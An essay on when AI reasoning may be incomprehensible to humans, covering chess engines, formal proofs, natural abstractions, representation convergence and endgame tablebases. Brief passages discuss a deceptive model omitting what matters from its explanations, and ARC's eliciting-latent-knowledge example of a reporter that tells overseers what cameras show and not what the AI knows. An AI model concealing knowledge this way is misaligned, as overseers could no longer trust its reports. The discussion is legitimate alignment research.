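# When AI reasoning could become incomprehensible to humans: complex constructed domains and the limits of human understanding

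## What it means for AI reasoning to be beyond human understanding

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now produce chess moves, mathematical proofs and scientific predictions that turn out to be correct even when nobody can say why. In *The Legibility Problem* (2026), the computational biologist Matthew Carter gives that name to the risk that AI-generated scientific knowledge becomes incompatible with human understanding, because its concepts do not map onto human ones or because its form suits other machines better than human investigators. Carter compares this to chess. The World Computer Chess Championship closed in 2024, after half a century, because stronger programs no longer had research value. Grandmasters now train with engines (chess-playing programs) whose moves they trust but often cannot explain. Carter expects the same to happen in science unless people build tools and institutions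 that translate machine findings for human readers.

How worried to be depends on what "cannot understand" means, and the phrase covers several quite different situations.

### Verification and understanding

Verifying a result means establishing that it is correct. Understanding it requires more, and in ordinary life people often have one without the other. A pocket calculator gives 31,120,819 for 4,871 times 6,389. Hardly anyone checks the answer, but this rarely matters, because most users learned long multiplication at school and could do this or any similar calculation by hand. A few could also explain why the method works.

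Metformin, the standard first drug for type 2 diabetes, is a harder case. Over 150 million people take it each year, according to *Controversial effects of metformin on human physiology and pathophysiology*, and doctors have prescribed it since the 1950s. It clearly lowers blood sugar, but how it does so remained unclear for decades. One early explanation was that it acts in the liver by blocking complex I, a protein assembly in the mitochondria, which produce the cell's energy. That explanation failed because blocking complex I requires a concentration that normal doses reach only in the gut.

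Sebo, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2026), in *Metformin inhibits mitochondrial complex I in intestinal epithelium to promote glycaemic control*, therefore looked in the gut. They bred mice whose intestinal cells made a yeast enzyme that does part of complex I's work and that metformin cannot block. The drug made the intestines take up glucose in ordinary mice but not in the altered ones. The blood-sugar effect of berberine, a plant compound with an unrelated structure, depended on the same target. The genetic work used only male mice, and the human evidence consists of blood measurements consistent with this mechanism, so the question may not be settled. But a mechanism lets researchers ask what a different molecule will do, which they could not do from seventy years of successful prescriptions. Metformin's history also counts against Carter's claim that discoveries people cannot interpret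 cannot be deployed. The drug needed trials, which are a form of verification, but it succeeded without an explanation.

Philosophers have tried to say what understanding adds to knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) points out that a person can know a single fact, such as that it is raining, without knowing why. Understanding involves seeing how things are connected. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of an unfamiliar one and predict how changing one part will affect the rest. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* describes the philosopher Alison Hills's account, in which understanding why something is so requires six abilities: following someone else's explanation, putting it in one's own words, inferring the fact from the explanation, inferring the explanation from the fact, and making each of those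 two inferences in a similar case with different details.

We can test most of what it means to understand an idea by checking whether someone can predict new cases with it, use it in a new setting, and explain why it holds.

Not everyone accepts that understanding consists of abilities like these. Christoph Kelp imagines an idle, all-knowing being that never draws an inference or makes a prediction. Kelp thinks this being would surely understand everything, so the abilities cannot be essential to understanding. Kelp may be right, but the tests are still much better evidence of understanding than the feeling of having understood. Many people are sure they know how the pedals drive a bicycle, then get the mechanism wrong when a psychologist asks.

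A chess engine's move shows how demanding the tests are. An engine searches through possible continuations, scores the positions it reaches, and outputs the move with the best prospects. In a 2019 game against Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion Viswanathan Anand pushed a pawn to d4. Stockfish, the strongest current engine, ranks a pawn move to c4 higher. It gives each move a score but no reason. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) developed a way to test proposed reasons by prediction. They gave a language model (an AI system that produces text) four positions that arose after an engine's best move and four that arose after a weaker one, and asked it to name a feature that separated the two groups. They then tried the feature on 24 positions the model had not seen. Eight of these were near misses, in which the player had started with the best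 move but later lost the advantage.

Many explanations failed here. For example, "Black has a pawn on d6" separated one pair of groups perfectly but was equally true of a near miss, so it didn't explain why the move was good. When the researchers just asked for explanations, the best of eight language models averaged 17% on this measure. The top score rose to 30% with a method that first collects general chess ideas and keeps those that occur more often in winning positions than in losing ones. Press and Golubev also showed rival explanations to fifteen titled players. When two players judged the same question, they agreed only 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance, so explanation seems to be a less reliable test than prediction, even with expert judges.

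Verification and understanding separate most clearly in mathematics, because a computer can do all the verifying. It can check each step of a proof written in the programming language Lean, and once the check succeeds, nobody has to rely on the author's reputation or care. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) asks what to make of a long proof that passes such a check but that nobody understands, including the people who prompted the AI system. He starts from the goal of solving as many problems as possible, but finds he must add that the solutions be verified, understood by mathematicians, digested and used by the community, and eventually absorbed into textbooks. By that standard, a proof no human can explain is incomplete even if it passes the computer's check. This is a proposal about what mathematicians should value, and an engineer who only needs the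 theorem to be true could reasonably reject it.

Tao also warns that AI prose can remove the signs of where a proof was difficult. Human authors usually show where they struggled, in an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and readers learn from those signs where to slow down. Without them, a proof can be easy to read but hard to learn from. So legibility, in the narrow sense of how easily a reader can follow reasoning as written, doesn't guarantee understanding. Carter's phrase "legibility problem" doesn't distinguish between the two.

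### Four reasons why reasoning may not be understood

A competent person could fail all three tests on a correct piece of machine reasoning for any of four reasons.

AI reasoning may be beyond human understanding because it is too long to read. Earlier studies collected in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) found that AI proofs tend to be verbose and to dwell on local details. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) discusses a 166-page proof that, as far as its author knew, nobody had yet read. The same essay reports a more relaxed view, that machine proofs have turned out to be badly written rather than unreadable, and that the writing will almost certainly improve. People can manage a long proof by editing it, dividing up the work and taking their time. The number of proofs is a worse problem than the length of any one of them. Tao expects AI systems to generate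 proofs faster than people can check them, write them up or referee them. The Erdős problems database, a website that collects open questions, already holds dozens of AI submissions, and no expert has vouched for a substantial number of them.

A short argument can be just as baffling if it rests on background that nobody has yet learned. No physicist in 1850 could have understood a page of quantum mechanics, however well it was written. Carter draws on the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, who held that scientific revolutions replace a field's concepts and that the old and new frameworks do not translate neatly into each other. Such changes used to take generations, but AI systems could bring them about in months. *The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026) describes a mild version that has already occurred. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture about distances between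 points in the plane with tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had thought to apply there. Those tools already existed, so geometers could study them. If an AI invents its own tools, people could still learn them, but it would take longer because someone would first have to extract and teach them.

In other cases, there is no short description to learn. The description length of something is the size of the shortest statement, in a given language, that specifies it exactly. A law of physics has a small description length compared with the events it covers. The description length of a table of random digits is about as large as the table, so a person can read, check and even memorise the table without ever finding a rule.

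Chess strategy seems to lie somewhere in between. Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, want descriptions of an engine's strategy to be compact but also faithful, so that a player can recover the right move in each position. These demands conflict because an opponent has about 35 legal moves at each turn, so a plan that covers just four replies in a row has some 1.5 million branches. Cui and colleagues pruned the branches to a few, had language models describe those in words, and gave the descriptions to language models playing 100 chess puzzles. The descriptions helped, though usually less than the raw list of branches did. Bare concepts such as "fork" or "king safety" mostly made little difference. This suggests that at least some of the engine's skill lies in details that familiar concepts leave out, although better wording might recover part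 of it. In an interview quoted in the paper, Anand said that people can still disagree with engines but "have lost the ability to explain why". Where no short rule exists, more teaching will not produce one, so the practical course is to learn rough rules, know roughly where they fail, and use the machine for the rest.

Finally, the reasoning may use a concept that humans cannot form. A concept here is a distinction that a mind or a model draws among cases and uses in its reasoning. Philosophers call a mind "cognitively closed" to a concept or theory if the mind's nature prevents it from ever grasping that concept or theory, and they disagree about whether humans are closed to anything. If humans are closed to a concept, study and better explanations would not help them understand it. At best, they could verify results that depend on it.

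Only this last case is a limit in principle on the human mind. A bigger team or a longer life would overcome the problem of length, and education would supply missing background. The absence of a short description is also a permanent obstacle, but it comes from the subject matter. A patternless table has no underlying rule, so a machine that has stored or searched through it doesn't know a rule that people lack.

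All four look much the same to an expert, who sees a correct result and cannot explain it. Failure to find a rule does not show that none exists. Lacking a concept today is also poor evidence of being unable to form it, since children routinely build concepts that they could not have expressed a few years earlier. A piece of AI reasoning ought to be called incomprehensible to humans only after attempts to shorten, teach and compress it have failed.

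### Opaque models and opaque products

Discussions of incomprehensible AI often slide between two objects, the system and the thing it makes. Keeping them apart takes a little machine learning.

A neural network is a very large formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training program sets the weights by feeding the network examples, measuring how far its output is from the desired one, adjusting every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeating this many times. When the trained network receives an input, it computes layers of intermediate values, called activations, before producing an output. An engineer can print out every weight and activation and still not know what they mean, because no person chose them and they carry no labels. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour by what happens inside it, for instance by finding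 a stable pattern of activations that tracks some feature of the input and affects the output. Researchers call such a pattern a representation.

A system can learn without people supplying the desired output. In self-play, it learns a game only by playing against itself, and the results of those games determine how its weights are adjusted. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess this way, starting with only the rules, and according to Carter, it surpassed every human and every other program in less than four hours.

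Opacity of the model means that people cannot tell what the network is computing, while opacity of the product means that they have the finished proof, design or theory but cannot follow it. Carter's essay is about products and explicitly sets interpretability aside. Jeannot draws the same distinction, treating the difficulty of interpreting AI models as a known limitation and warning of a newer danger that the theories they generate could become inaccessible too. Scientists would then still have predictions but no longer be able to explain why the world is as it is.

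Neither kind of opacity implies the other. A language model that nobody can interpret may write a proof that any graduate student can follow. Conversely, a programmer can write a few pages of clear code that plays out every line of a small game, and the resulting table of best moves may baffle everyone who studies it. Progress in understanding one kind does not carry over to the other either. Press and Golubev, for example, say that their scores measure how well an idea separates good positions from bad ones, not whether the engine's computation uses that idea.

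A chain of thought is the text a language model writes while working towards an answer. It is a product, since anyone can read it, but people mostly read it hoping to learn what the model is computing, and it may or may not be a good guide to that.

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose using conversation more deliberately, alongside "inspective" methods that examine a network's internals. They want models to act as teachers that keep track of what each user knows and introduce unfamiliar concepts a step at a time. They imagine a chess tutor that coins a word for an idea no human player has, then sets puzzles until the student can use it. This would help people who lack the background to follow a model's reasoning, but it would not help with a strategy that has no short description. Kim and colleagues also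 concede that the approach is poorly suited to high-stakes safety work, because a deceptive model could leave out whatever mattered.

### Constructed domains

Chess and formal proof, unlike the biology of metformin, are constructed domains, meaning settings whose rules or contents people or machines made rather than found in nature. Simulated worlds are another example. One hypothesis is that the gaps between machine reasoning and human understanding are widest in such domains. Human concepts developed through experience of the physical and social world, and an AI system that learns about that world has the same things to describe. In a constructed domain, people and the AI system may share little beyond the rules.

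## Why artificial environments may produce concepts people do not share

The idea that machine reasoning is hardest to follow in constructed domains starts from the premise that learners that have to predict the same world benefit from the same shortcuts. To work out where a thrown stone will land, for example, it helps a person or a machine to track its speed and direction and ignore its colour. A system that learns about a domain whose regularities differ from those of the physical and social world may well find shortcuts there, but nothing steers it towards the ones people already use.

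In a comment on a newsletter that the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah posted to the forum LessWrong, Donald Hobson noted that humans evolved in an environment that contained trees, where it was useful to predict them. He would therefore be more surprised by an incomprehensible concept that was useful in that environment than by one from somewhere else. This is only a claim about likelihood, and Hobson's own examples show that people can learn concepts well beyond their ancestral environment. Entropy (roughly, a measure of disorder) and inclusive genetic fitness (an organism's success in spreading its genes, including through relatives) are useful ideas that nobody had for most of history. Finding them took a rare genius or a lot of experimental evidence, but students now learn both. So even if constructed domains produce more concepts that people lack, people might still be able to learn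 them.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

A natural abstraction is a summary of part of the world that many different kinds of learner would arrive at. In *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, John Wentworth (2021) proposed that the physical world is full of them. He thinks that only a little of the detail in most systems matters to anything far away, and that the short summaries that capture this detail are the concepts people already use. He expects a wide variety of minds and machines to learn approximately the same concepts. If they do, he says, aligning AI systems (making them do what people intend) would become dramatically simpler.

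His standard example, which he repeats in the 2025 update to *The Plan*, is a box of gas. Every time two molecules collide, any uncertainty about their velocities grows, so an observer who starts with even a tiny error soon knows nothing useful about individual molecules. Only the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box remain predictable. This limit comes from the gas and depends very little on the observer's mind. A superintelligence would also start with some uncertainty about a real gas, so it would be left with the same few quantities as a human physicist.

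It is much less clear that small details can be ignored in a constructed domain, because any detail the rules preserve may matter later. In chess, moving one pawn by one square can turn a won position into a draw, and no random noise erases that difference over the next twenty moves.

*Abstractions are not Natural*, another forum post, objects more broadly, arguing that learners share concepts almost entirely because the learners themselves are similar. A system with a black-and-white camera will not form the concept "blue". Honeybees recognise a dance that means there is nectar 40 metres away, but humans needed years of study to work it out because their own goals did not require them to notice it.

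The post illustrates the role of goals with a game on a six-by-six grid of black and white squares. The player moves a cursor and can flip the colour of the square it is on. The final score is one point for each black square in the top half and each white square in the bottom half. A program with plenty of memory could store a separate instruction for each of the 36 squares. If training penalised long programs, the result would probably use the categories "top half" and "bottom half" instead. If the scoring changed to give points for black squares in the central four-by-four block and white squares around the rim, a short program would need the categories "middle" and "rim", even though the grid and the player's view of it had not changed.

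A commenter who defends the hypothesis replied that learners need mostly the same environment, but not the same senses or goals. People cannot see infrared or radio waves, yet both became useful concepts as human capabilities grew. On this view, each environment has a definite set of natural abstractions. A narrow or weak agent will use some of them, while a highly capable, general one needs nearly all. The commenter accepted that the hypothesis would be false if capable, general agents with different goals failed to converge on the same abstractions.

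This is a good reply for the physical world, where very different goals depend on the same facts. Knowing about trees helps someone build a house, find fruit or hide from a bear. The reply is weaker for the grid game. Each round starts from a random pattern and the player can only flip squares, so the scoring rule is almost the only thing worth learning. In a domain like that, which concepts are useful depends largely on the goal.

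### When one mind's concepts translate into another's

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved a theorem about part of this. In their setup, two agents, Alice and Bob, observe two parts of a system, X₁ and X₂, and make the same predictions about them. Each explains the observations with hidden variables, called latents, as a physicist might explain two thermometer readings by the temperature of the room. Alice's latents may look nothing like Bob's. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of his, so that anyone who knew Bob's could calculate hers.

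The answer involves two conditions. The first, mediation, means that once the latent Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

The other is redundancy, which means that either part is enough to work out the latent on its own:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that meets both conditions "natural". The temperature of a gas at equilibrium nearly meets them. An observer can estimate the temperature from any reasonably large chunk of the gas, and once they know it, the detailed state of one chunk gives almost no further information about a distant one.

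A natural latent translates because Bob's latent has to contain it. The theorem assumes that Bob's latent satisfies mediation, so it must account for everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common. That includes Alice's latent, because she can work it out from either part alone. Natural latents are also the only ones guaranteed to translate. Bob's latent could be just a copy of X₁, or just a copy of X₂, since both satisfy mediation. For Alice's latent to translate whatever model Bob chooses, it must therefore be recoverable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

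The paper's example uses a coin of unknown bias, with every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely at the start. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias satisfies mediation exactly, because the flips are independent given the bias. The majority result is nearly redundant, because the two batches will usually agree.

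The uncertainty that remains once the exact bias is known can be measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a single flip of a fair coin. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the two majorities are likely to disagree only if the bias is between about 0.47 and 0.53. That covers 0.06 of the possible range, and the uncertainty inside it is roughly one bit, so the average is about 0.06 bits. Wentworth and Lorell's exact calculation gives 0.058. Their theorem allows an error of at most the mediation error, which is zero here, plus twice the redundancy error, or about 0.12 bits in total. Someone who thinks only in terms of exact biases can therefore almost always answer a question from someone who thinks only in terms of "heads coins" and "tails coins".

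The guarantee disappears if each batch is a single flip of the same coin. The bias still satisfies mediation, but redundancy fails because one flip reveals very little about the bias. A head on the first flip raises the chance of a head on the second only from one half to two thirds, which leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty about the second flip, out of a possible 1.

Now suppose that everyone knows the coin is fair. The first thousand flips then carry no information about the second thousand, and the only "latent" anyone could recover from both is a constant. The theorem still holds, but observers have no informative latent to translate. An observer could invent a name for batches that end in three heads, but other observers would have no reason to invent the same one. Constructed domains can lack this redundancy between parts to varying degrees, and chess endings with few pieces may have little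 of it.

If Alice is a person and Bob is a machine, the theorem guarantees that her natural latents can be calculated from the machine's latents, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to give the machine instructions in human terms. For people to understand a machine's new concept, the roles have to be reversed, so the machine's latent has to be natural, and the human model has to predict the same observations and already explain how the parts interact. The theorem's assumptions fail when a machine predicts things that people cannot, which is when it is most interesting. Even when the assumptions hold, Wentworth and Lorell point out that the agents still have to do the hard work of finding out which words refer to which latents.

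### Evidence that separately trained networks converge

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality as they become larger and more capable, even if they learn from different kinds of data. One of their main tests compared a vision model with a language model on pictures and matching captions. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that produced the most similar activations in the vision model. They did the same for its caption in the language model, then counted how many of the ten captions belonged to the ten pictures. The overlap with vision models was greater for more capable language models.

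In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found two problems with the measurements. With a fixed number of examples, some similarity scores rise as the networks get wider, even when the networks are unrelated. Researchers also tended to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gave deeper models more chances to score high by chance. To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, recalculated the scores many times, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced.

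Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of models, using 1,024 captioned pictures. One common global score, which compares the whole pattern of similarities among all the items, became less correlated with language-model capability, falling from 0.86 to 0.45. For neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85, and video showed the same contrast. The representations of different models increasingly match in which things are close together, but apparently not in how close they are. Gröger and colleagues named this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student.

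Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), however, conclude in *From Plato to Aristotle* that global convergence is still an open question. They showed that the correction can itself remove a trend when researchers apply it to the best match over many layers. For one family of language models, LLaMA-1, it turned a rising trend of 0.68 into a falling one of −0.85, and they could predict the drop from features of the individual models, without comparing them. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its direction.

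Shi and colleagues also looked at a finding by Koepke and colleagues that neighbour overlap collapses on larger sets of examples. With more examples, the ten nearest neighbours of any picture are closer to it, so the same test measures agreement on finer distinctions. Two models might both place dogs near wolves but differ on which of fifty similar dogs is nearest to a given dog. Shi and colleagues think this explains at least part of the collapse.

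A more philosophical worry is that similar patterns need not mean the same thing. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that the Platonic hypothesis could lead researchers to mistake spurious correlation for genuine representation, and recommends studying what the patterns do when a system performs a task. This seems right, because lists of neighbours test only whether a pattern tracks something, not whether the model uses it.

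Still, the local agreement is decent evidence that learners of the same world group things in similar ways, and against the strongest form of the objection about senses, since one set of models learned from pixels and the other from words. But all these networks learned from photographs, videos and text that people made. The comparisons do not cover networks that learned only a game or a formal system, so they provide little evidence about how learners group things without a shared world.

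### Whether stronger systems become easier to understand

In an August 2019 interview, Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at Berkeley, predicted that AI systems would become more interpretable as they became more powerful (AI Impacts, *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, 2019). He reasoned that a system trained on a narrow set of examples can rely on strange features that would be useless elsewhere. Image classifiers of the time, for example, had detectors for things like "lemon tennis balls". A system that has to handle a much wider range of situations needs features that apply more broadly, such as objects, three-dimensional space, agency and deception.

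One of the interviewers asked why such systems wouldn't skip the features humans use and go straight to better ones. Shah said they would eventually move beyond human features but would probably use them first, and admitted this was more an intuition than an argument. In the later newsletter, Shah guessed that even systems ten times as intelligent as people would probably still use concepts people can understand.

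A commenter on the newsletter objected that this treats concepts as points on a line from bad to good, with human concepts somewhere along it. If concepts can vary in many directions, a machine's concepts could go from subhuman to superhuman without ever resembling ours. Shah agreed with a reply that the world narrows the options a great deal, since even aliens would notice trees. Hobson then suggested comparing a network's odd concepts with those of small children. If the network's are just worse versions of human concepts, children should have similar ones. If children's mistakes look quite different, there is probably more than one route from subhuman to superhuman concepts.

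The interpretability researcher Chris Olah had a similar view to Shah's. Evan Hubinger describes it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), with the warning that this is Hubinger's own interpretation. Olah drew a curve of how interpretable models are as they get stronger. It starts high because anyone can read the coefficients of a simple model such as linear regression. It then dips because mid-strength networks lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use confused ones instead. The curve rises as models approach human level and their concepts become clearer. Olah had noticed, for example, that the image classifier InceptionV1 was easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet. He expected the curve to fall again beyond human level, as concepts stay crisp but become "quite alien". Hubinger suspected that this last fall might only affect unaided humans, and that people working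 with AI assistance could still interpret the models.

Seven years later, the rising part of the curve looks fairly accurate. Wentworth and Lorell wrote in 2025 that neural networks seem to contain huge amounts of structure that people can interpret, and the growth in neighbour overlap fits the idea that better models learn similar distinctions. But neither tests the curve directly. Even a perfect match between two networks could consist of distinctions that people don't understand.

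The falling part of Olah's curve is harder to judge because AI systems passed human level at different times in different fields. Chess engines did so long ago, and experiments by Press and Golubev and by Cui and colleagues suggest that familiar chess concepts explain only part of what makes engine moves good. But the OpenAI model's disproof of the conjecture about distances used tools that mathematicians already had. These examples are only indirect evidence, because they show whether people can understand what AI systems produce, while Olah's curve is about the inside of models. Still, they suggest that a single curve for all of AI is too simple. The fall may come early in a closed game that a system learns by self-play, and much later in a field that it learns from human writing.

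### Ontology mismatch

An ontology is the set of things and properties that a mind or model uses to describe its world. Two ontologies can match in part. In the discussion under Shah's newsletter, Richard Ngo accepted that the world largely determines the concept "tree", but thought that "betrayal" depends on how human minds work. A machine could therefore have the first concept without the second. Shah replied that "betrayal" will also be useful to any system that has to deal with humans.

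Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, expects much larger differences. In a 2022 list of reasons for pessimism, he called AI thinking "utterly alien on a staggering scale". Wentworth quotes this in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024) and concludes that Yudkowsky basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis. Wentworth gives Yudkowsky a 10–20% chance of being basically right about this.

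Yudkowsky's comment on that post was milder. He would not be surprised to find recognisable thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects a worse match for concepts that involve possible actions, and the worst for concepts that depend on the thinker's own workings. For example, an AI might have no sense of effort, so instead of the concept "easy to understand" it might sort problems by how well seven different methods work on them. Lucius Bushnaq replied, much as Shah had about betrayal, that people use concepts like these to describe themselves, so an AI that needs to predict people will need them too.

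I think this answer is strong for a chatbot, which predicts and responds to people. It does not apply to a system that only plays a game or optimises an antenna. Such a system can do its task without a model of human beings, so it does not need to learn concepts that exist because of how human minds work.

In 2021 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, framed ontology mismatch as a technical problem called "eliciting latent knowledge". In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and has learned to predict what the cameras will show. A thief takes the diamond and tampers with the cameras so that the picture looks normal. The AI's internal model may well represent the theft. Its owners want it to answer "Is the diamond still there?" based on that model.

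If the AI represents the vault in terms of objects and places, getting it to report whether the diamond is there means finding the right representation and connecting it to the answer. If it uses some other ontology, it may have nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "there", and the owners would need a translator. They could train one on cases where they already know the answer. But a translator that reports what a person would believe after watching the cameras could do just as well on those cases. It would be wrong only when the camera footage is misleading, and those are the cases where the owners need the translator.

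In the discussion with Shah, Wentworth described an extreme version of the mismatch, in which an AI could in principle predict everything a person does by simulating molecules, without treating any of them as part of someone who means something. Shah thought the systems people actually build would be able to work at the level of human meaning. Wentworth's later post describes a less extreme possibility, in which human concepts can be translated faithfully into the AI's internal language, but the translation is very long. This is again a problem of description length, since a concept that takes one word in English might take a book in the AI's language, and the reverse could also be true.

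People can ask a clear question about the diamond, but in an invented formal system or an unfamiliar game, they may not know which features are worth asking about.

### From small games to worlds built by machines

Constructed domains vary in how much the machine contributes. In a small game with fixed rules, people wrote the rules and the machine only chooses moves. A computer may even be able to list every position. People also tend to keep playing games that human concepts can handle and forget the ones that feel arbitrary. As a result, people and machines share more concepts in a game like chess than its rules alone would suggest, in the positions people usually reach, though not necessarily in others.

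Formal mathematics also has fixed rules, but a machine can add any number of definitions and intermediate results. Mathematicians generally prefer definitions that connect to things they already understand, but a proof checker such as Lean accepts any definition that obeys its rules. Machine mathematics still resembles human mathematics because people usually choose the theorem, and because language models learned much of their mathematics from human papers. A system that chose its own theorems and learned only from its own proofs would share fewer concepts with us.

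When an AI system designs a device, such as a circuit or a scientific instrument, it can determine the form of the whole object. People can still use physics to understand the design, which they can't do with a game, because light and electric current behave the same way in any device. Engineers can also take measurements and see what happens when they change a part. But they normally understand a device by dividing it into components with separate jobs, and a program that optimises only for performance may not produce a design that divides this way.

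AI systems contribute most in worlds they build and extend themselves, such as software environments or communities of agents that write their own rules and messages. New agents would learn from regularities that earlier agents created, and after enough rounds these regularities might have little to do with anything a person has encountered. Unlike in the other domains, people might not know the rules.

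This ordering ranks environments by how much machines contribute to them, which may not match how hard they are for people to understand. The correct moves in a tiny game could follow no short rule, while a huge artificial world could be full of regularities. That world's concepts might even be natural latents, easy to recover from many parts of it and useful to everyone in it. People would then lack only background knowledge, and could study the world much as an anthropologist studies an unfamiliar society, provided it didn't change faster than they could learn.

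## Chess endings solved by computer without a rule people can use

Chess endings, in which only a few pieces remain, are one of the simplest constructed domains where computers have found correct answers that people don't fully understand. For small numbers of pieces, computers have worked out the result of every legal position under perfect play. A database called an endgame tablebase stores these results for a given set of pieces. Each entry shows whether the position is a win, a draw or a loss, and usually some measure of how far away the win is. Building a tablebase doesn't require machine learning.

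### Working backwards from checkmate

To solve the ending of king and queen against king, a program first lists all the possible positions. It needs to consider only ten squares for the lone king, because rotating or reflecting the board turns every other square into one of them. The other king has at most 60 squares and the queen 62, which makes 10 × 60 × 62 = 37,200 arrangements, a few hundred of which are illegal or duplicates. Each can occur with either side to move.

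The program marks every position in which Black is in checkmate as lost for Black. It then repeats two steps:

1. If White is to move and at least one move leads to a position marked as lost for Black, mark the position as won for White.
2. If Black is to move, has a legal move, and every legal move leads to a position marked as won for White, mark the position as lost for Black.

Each round marks positions one move further from mate, so the round in which a position is marked gives the length of the win. Once a round marks no new positions, all the unmarked ones are draws. In endings with more pieces, a capture leads to an ending with fewer pieces, so the program needs the table for that ending first.

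A second program can verify the whole table by checking that each entry agrees with the entries one move away. Neither program uses an idea such as "drive the king to the edge of the board", and the table doesn't contain one.

### Queen against rook

In the 1970s Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, built a table of about four million positions for king and queen against king and rook. Chess masters could normally win this ending with the queen against any human opponent. At a conference in Toronto in 1977, Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence champion, and Lawrence Day, the Canadian champion, tried to win it against the table. Van Emden and Vellino's *From Chinese Room to Human Window* quotes an account by the British AI researcher Donald Michie. Berliner and Day failed repeatedly, then wanted to know the key ideas behind the defence. Thompson could not tell them, because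 his table held only a best move for each position.

Walter Browne, the US champion, tried to win one such ending in 1978 against Belle, Thompson's chess computer. A player can claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, so Browne had fifty moves to win the rook or give mate. Perfect play never needs more than 31. Browne conceded a draw after 45 moves of the first game (DavidMMIX, *Browne v Belle*). He then prepared for a rematch and won the rook on the fiftieth move (Rubery, 2021, *MARK RUBERY CHESS*). The last 16 moves of that win relied on repeated zugzwang, where a player would be safe if they could pass but must make a move that weakens their position.

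Rubery also passes on two stories from Frederic Friedel of the chess company ChessBase. In the 1980s Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov, both world champions, hurriedly tried to win the ending against a computer and failed. In 1993 Peter Leko, aged 14, said that of course he could win it, and also failed. The next morning he said he had worked out the strategy in bed in the dark, and he beat the computer with flawless play.

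The grandmaster John Nunn described part of what makes the ending hard. In his "third-rank defence", the defender moves the rook back and forth along one rank, which is easy to do. In the position Rubery shows, White can break this defence by moving the queen away from a square where it seems to dominate the board. The queen can then switch to the other side and give a series of checks that force the rook off its rank. White mates in 19 moves with best play. Other moves also win, but every winning line includes at least one move that isn't obvious.

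A player who learns this can recognise the defence, break it in unfamiliar positions, and explain why the queen has to retreat. So humans can understand the ending. Berliner and Day failed because nobody had yet worked out and taught the necessary ideas, and because the players who thought they understood the ending had only tested themselves against people who defended it badly.

### Two bishops against a knight

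The ending of two bishops against a knight was a harder test. In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a defensive set-up that they thought would hold the draw, and players long accepted this. Thompson's table showed that the bishops generally win, although winning the knight can take 66 moves. The endgame-study magazine EG reported the result in 1983 with a sample line, in which Black loses the knight in the last dozen or so moves whether it stays near its king or runs away. EG warned against trusting computers blindly in such unfamiliar territory but found the demonstration convincing. In 1988 the world chess federation extended the fifty-move limit to 75 for this ending and five others, then restored the old limit in 1992.

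John Roycroft, a leading expert on endings who edited EG, worked with Michie and used the database to try to master this ending. He could look up the best move in any position, but even after long study he had not reliably mastered it.

Roycroft's difficulty suggests that access to every correct move is a poor way to learn a method for playing the ending, though one expert's experience doesn't prove that no learnable method exists. Leko needed to find only a few ideas before he could work out the moves himself. Roycroft was given the moves and had to find the ideas that connected them, over a much longer win.

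### Wins that take more than 500 moves

Adding pieces makes the wins much longer. In 1991 Lewis Stiller found a six-piece position in which White needs 262 moves to force checkmate. The chess writer Tim Krabbé, who played through Stiller's long wins, wrote that a grandmaster understands the moves no better than someone who learned chess yesterday.

In 2018 Bojun Guo finished a complete set of seven-piece tables, which covers 423,836,835,667,331 positions. Lichess' *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete* gives the longest win as 517 moves (1,034 half-moves), counted to "conversion", which means mate or a capture or promotion that leads to a simpler won ending. Counted to mate, the longest seven-piece win is 549 moves. In that position, White promotes a pawn to a knight after six moves, and the physicist Marc Bourzutschky says in ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview*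 (2022) that the real complexity starts there.

The longest win Bourzutschky has found so far in eight-piece endings takes 584 moves to conversion, from a position where White has two bishops on squares of the same colour. Many people had expected wins of over 1,000 moves. His searches cover only part of the eight-piece endings, so the record may be broken. In 2026 a programmer reported two full eight-piece tables in a forum thread (syzygy, in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*), but one was for the unlikely case of six knights against a bare king.

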